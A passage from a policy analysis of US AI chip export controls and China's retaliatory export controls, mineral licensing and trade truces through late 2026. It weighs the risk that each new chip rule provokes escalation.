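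A month later, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2026年第30号 公布将14家欧盟实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026) added 14 entities from eight EU countries to China's export control list. They include the German arms maker Rheinmetall, the Czech truck maker Tatra and a Polish technical university.

China has also started to restrict exports of its own AI technology, though under the Foreign Trade Law rather than the Export Control Law. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The additions relate to large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

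Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register, but do not need permission, before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad or before a foreign party takes control of the owner. The notice does not mention any foreign measure as a reason.

### What is suspended and what is not

The one-year truce was due to run out in November 2026. After trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, both governments extended it by only two months.

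| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese controls of 9 October 2025 on rare earths, batteries and diamonds | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Unreliable Entity List measures on 11 US firms (April 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Control-list measures on 16 US firms (April 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
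| US affiliates rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force, never suspended |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | In force, never suspended |

BIS extended the American suspension in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Washington had also held back on Entity List additions. By July 2026, BIS had gone eight months without one, which Kharon says was the longest gap since 2008.

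The licensing of April 2025 is the most important exception. RSIS specifies that the deal between Trump and Xi suspended the rare-earth measures China issued that October. The April controls, which had stopped car factories, stayed in place. Exporters of the seven rare earths still need a licence, so China can slow the supply again without a new rule. The older licence requirements for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony also remain, because China suspended only the stricter treatment of the United States that it added in December 2024.

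China keeps some control even while the measures are suspended. Chinese companies may apply to deal with the 11 firms on the Unreliable Entity List, and officials will approve applications that qualify, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). They would not need to apply to deal with an unlisted company. Each dual-use export to the 16 firms on the control list needs a licence, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). This is close to the normal treatment of any foreign buyer.

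A new American rule on AI chips tested the extended truce within a week. On 16 November, BIS filed controls on data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts some American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

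MOFCOM responded on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

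## What do they show about the risk of escalation from US AI chip controls?

China has responded in some way to most major US chip controls, so a new one risks retaliation. But the most damaging Chinese measures followed tariffs, and the widest package followed the affiliates rule. China's control of mineral supplies gave these measures more force than its 2020 laws did.

The usual argument for expecting worse has four steps:

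1. China has legal tools to answer US export controls in kind.
2. It has used them after US technology controls.
3. Its answers have grown.
4. Each new chip control therefore carries a rising expected cost.

The expected harm from retaliation is the chance that China retaliates multiplied by the damage if it does. Only actions China would not have taken otherwise count. If MOFCOM would have restricted graphite anyway to help Chinese battery makers, the graphite controls are not a harm caused by the chip rule that came three days earlier.

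Medeiros and Polk call the chip controls of October 2022 a watershed that pushed Chinese officials to put export controls at the centre of their economic coercion. The controls came shortly before Xi Jinping's speech to the 20th Party Congress, in which he called for better mechanisms against foreign sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction". The article places them just days after the speech, but its own footnotes date them to 7 October, and the congress opened on 16 October. The controls may therefore have influenced the speech, though party leaders' reports take months to draft. Either way, China had already had the Export Control Law for almost two years, and waited another nine months before restricting gallium and germanium.

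### What followed each chip control

The table lists seven US chip measures and the Chinese step that came after each. It draws on Medeiros and Polk, on a chronology by Cui Fan, the trade scholar and ministry adviser whom Geopolitechs translated, and on *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

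| US chip measure | Chinese step that followed | Legal basis | Weak point in the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first AI chip controls | March 2023: security review of the memory-chip maker Micron | Cybersecurity rules | Gap of roughly five months |
| 17 October 2023: tighter controls | 20 October 2023: graphite licences | Export Control Law | Applied to every country |
| 2 December 2024: tighter controls | 3 December: minerals ban; 9 December: antitrust case against Nvidia | Export Control Law; antitrust law | None obvious |
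| 13 January 2025: AI chip export rule | Mid-January: 11 arms makers listed | Unreliable Entity List | China cited Taiwan |
| 13 May 2025: guidance against using Huawei's AI chips | Halt in rare-earth exports, by CSIS's account | Export Control Law | Licensing had begun in April, after US tariffs |
| 12 September 2025: 13 Chinese chip firms added to the Entity List | 13 September: two trade investigations over chips | Trade law | Talks were due the next day |
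| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | Threat of countermeasures; no known action by early December | None | Very recent |

Between 2 January and 4 April 2025, China never went more than 31 days without a new listing or mineral control, so almost any US action would have been followed closely by a Chinese measure. The listings of mid-January 2025 are therefore poor evidence that China retaliates against chip controls. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation for China's measures in December 2024 and October 2023, which came within one and three days of new US chip controls, when such measures were still rare.

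In some of its clearest responses to chip controls, China used neither of the 2020 tools. In May 2023, its internet regulator ruled that Micron had failed a security review and barred operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and telecoms companies, from buying the company's products. Three months later, Intel's purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower collapsed because China's market regulator did not rule by the approval deadline. Medeiros and Polk read both as retaliation for the 2022 controls. However, Micron also had a separate dispute with China because it had pushed Washington to act against a Chinese competitor, Fujian Jinhua, over stolen trade secrets.

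The Nvidia case concerns its 2019 takeover of the networking company Mellanox, which China had approved with conditions. The regulator did not say which conditions it thought Nvidia had broken, but Chinese commentators argued that Nvidia had promised to keep supplying AI processors to China. If that is the complaint, Nvidia is in the same position as a supplier that stops shipping to Huawei.

Counting only the Export Control Law and the Unreliable Entity List therefore misses part of the retaliation. But the same cases also make the two tools look less important, because China was able to punish an American chip company in 2023 without using either of them.

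### Have the answers grown because of chip controls?

China's responses to US measures grew from 2023 to 2025, but the two largest followed measures that were not specific to chips. The rare-earth licensing of April 2025 came after tariffs, and the October 2025 package came after the affiliates rule.

The best candidate for damaging Chinese retaliation against an AI chip measure came in May 2025. After the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere in the world would break American export rules, CSIS reports, China "stopped rare earth exports entirely". But exports had already slowed sharply under the licensing China introduced in April, so the effect of the chip guidance is hard to separate from that of the tariffs.

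Earlier forecasts were fairly accurate. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 prediction about niches in supply chains fits China's controls on gallium and rare earths. In April 2025, Medeiros and Polk expected China to use its new tools faster, "perhaps markedly", and they were right for six months. Then the truce of November 2025 suspended much of what China had added. A forecast of steady growth would have missed that suspension, as well as China's new controls on Japan and Europe, which were unrelated to chips.

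### Laws as threats

In *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare*, Rao (2025), a law professor at Boston University, attributes the growth to a failure of deterrence. Rao asks why China wrote these laws when it could already retaliate without them. In 2017, for example, it shut supermarkets owned by the South Korean company Lotte after Seoul agreed to host a missile-defence system. Such reprisals harm China immediately by disrupting business and frightening investors.

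Rao argues that a law is a more credible threat than an angry statement because it takes officials to run, imposes compliance costs on companies, and leads the Chinese public to expect action. If the United States ignores the threat, China has to carry it out or lose credibility, and nationalist pressure at home also pushes it to act. The companion law review article, *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (Rao 2025), draws on interviews for this argument.

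On this theory, each new chip control shows that China failed to deter Washington, so retaliation should keep growing for as long as Washington adds controls. Medeiros and Polk instead attribute China's early restraint to unfinished tools and officials who had little experience with them. If China's responses grew mainly because its officials were learning, the growth should slow now that the regulations are complete.

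Two Chinese threats from 2026 provide a small test of the risk of escalation. On 30 July, after the US telecoms regulator barred new models of foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots, MOFCOM promised countermeasures if Washington "insists on going its own way", according to China Daily's *New US curbs slammed as act of bullying* (2026). Six days later it imposed case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States, banned dealings with six American entities over Xinjiang sanctions, and introduced a security review of imported printers and copiers, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). The ministry called its measures "overall restrained".

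MOFCOM used almost the same words on 17 November about the rule on remote access to AI chips, but a week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban. This is only weak evidence against Rao's prediction. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the chip rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. Beijing was hosting the summit and had reasons not to spoil it. China also let several similar American restrictions pass over a period of months before it took the August measures, so it may still act over the chip rule, which came out less than three weeks ago.

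### Was October 2025 an escalation?

Cui argues, in Geopolitechs' translation, that China's package of 9 October 2025 responded in kind to about 20 new US restrictions imposed after the two governments met in Madrid in mid-September. He says the affiliates rule alone raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. The day after the US published that rule, the Dutch government froze control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, which Cui attributes to American pressure. US officials called China's response "out of the blue", but MOFCOM says it had notified Washington through a dialogue on export controls. Cui thinks both sides may be telling the truth, and that American departments failed to talk to each other.

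Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the package an escalation. As Cui summarises his case, an equivalent American step would be to require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of any chip made with US technology. Washington has not done that. (The translation at one point gives Doshi's name as David Sacks.)

Cui responds by asking what would not count as escalation. China could have copied the American system more exactly, with easy treatment for friendly countries and near-automatic refusal for the United States, but Washington might not have preferred that. This is a good reply to the charge of unfairness, but not to Doshi's point about reach, because the affiliates rule restricted dealings with particular companies, while Announcement 61 could have required licences from manufacturers with no part in the dispute.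 Cui also writes that reciprocity need not mean "equal in scale", so an American official who accepted his account would still have to plan for a Chinese response larger than the original US measure.

A senior US official told the Financial Times that China could not have written such complex rules in two weeks, and that the affiliates rule was an excuse. Cui also thinks China prepared in advance, and traces the plan for controls abroad to a Communist Party decision of October 2019. If China already has measures prepared, a US chip control may affect little more than when it uses them, and dropping the control might only delay the Chinese measure. But a prepared measure can also sit unused for years if nothing provokes China to use it, and Article 49 is a small example of this from between December 2024 and October 2025.

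### Chips and minerals in the same bargain

One clause of Announcement 61 dealt with chips and AI directly. MOFCOM would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials for either. The same applied to rare earths for research on AI with potential military uses. MOFCOM would normally refuse exports to military users. Case-by-case review let it slow supplies to AI chip makers without announcing a ban, and speed them up again as part of a deal.

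The United States had by then shown that it would make such deals, although it had long insisted that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation. In May 2025, it restricted sales of ethane and chip-design software to China, reportedly because China was slow to resume rare-earth exports. At talks in London on 9 and 10 June, the United States agreed to lift a series of restrictions, and China agreed to approve qualified export licences. Cui, in Geopolitechs, thinks this was probably the first time the United States had made concessions on its export controls in talks with China.

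It is less certain that China also obtained AI chips in exchange for minerals. CSIS says the London deal in June included licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker processor designed for China. But Cui's chronology dates news of the licences to mid-July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, so lobbying could explain them equally well. If CSIS is right, the deal added a danger that the four-step argument omits. Because retaliation won concessions, China has a reason to retaliate again, whether or not doing so deters the next American rule.

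The US then made a larger concession, which China mostly declined. After Trump and Xi met in late 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. In January 2026, the US eased its licensing and imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the US on their way to China. It approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

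Few of the H200s reached the mainland. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. China began to admit some in August under its own import licences. By November, several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

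AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December 2026, the US allows some H200 sales to China, but Nvidia is making none. The US still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips there.

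Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This gives us less reason to expect fierce retaliation over every chip, because a government that turns away H200s is unlikely to accept serious losses to obtain them.

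The November rule may provoke Beijing more than a ban on H200 shipments would, because it threatens Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China's August approvals required companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Beijing could therefore protect its own chipmakers and still let Chinese AI companies use Nvidia hardware abroad.

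### Where the leverage comes from

The rare-earth licences did far more harm than the Unreliable Entity List because buyers had few alternatives, not because the licences had a better legal basis. An estimate of the harm from Chinese retaliation against a new chip control should therefore focus less on Chinese statutes and more on which inputs China dominates, how large foreign stocks of them are, and how long it would take to replace them.

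The law still has some effect on how China uses this leverage. A licensing system lets officials adjust supplies by mineral and by country, and Rao cites customs data in which exports to some countries, but not others, rebounded after the first collapse. Licensing also gives both governments something they can formally suspend. An informal embargo would be harder to give up in a negotiation, since China would first have to admit that it existed.

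Industrial policy also makes it harder to judge how far US chip controls drive China's restrictions. China banned exports of rare earth processing technology in December 2023 and moved to restrict battery technology in January 2025. Both measures protect a lead that China would want to keep even without US chip controls. But a government can have an industrial reason for a measure and still time it as retaliation. China's December 2024 minerals ban applied only to the United States and came a day after new US chip controls, which is hard to explain as industrial policy alone.

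Retaliation also becomes less effective with use. Rao warns in a law review article that if China follows through on its threats, supply chains could move elsewhere. This is a real problem for the claim that the harm from retaliation will keep growing, but the shift is slow. CSIS reports that in the first two months of China's 2026 controls on Japan, exports of the controlled products to Japan fell 43 percent and rare-earth shipments fell 78 percent. Japan was still that exposed nine months after the 2025 shortage.

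US controls gradually lose their effect in the same way. When the US cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025, the Chinese government directed money to domestic developers, and its push to support them continued after the US lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

### Proposals for restraint

CSIS recommends that Washington stop using export controls as bargaining chips and reserve them for narrow security purposes. It recommends coordinating controls in small groups of allies because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for dual-use controls, takes three years on average to agree on a change. It also wants Washington and Beijing to discuss common limits on how they add items and companies to their lists, how they check end users, and how far their rules apply abroad.

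Cui borrows three mechanisms from trade negotiations: a standstill on new restrictions during talks, a gradual rollback of old ones, and a promise not to undo what the two sides have agreed. CSIS and Cui both want more predictable rules, but they would probably disagree about AI chips, because CSIS supports targeted controls on military technology and Cui's rollback would open the chip controls to negotiation.

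A standstill would also need to define "new". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies evading existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right. Until the rule came out, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). The rule therefore closed a gap in an old control by removing access that China had never agreed to give up.
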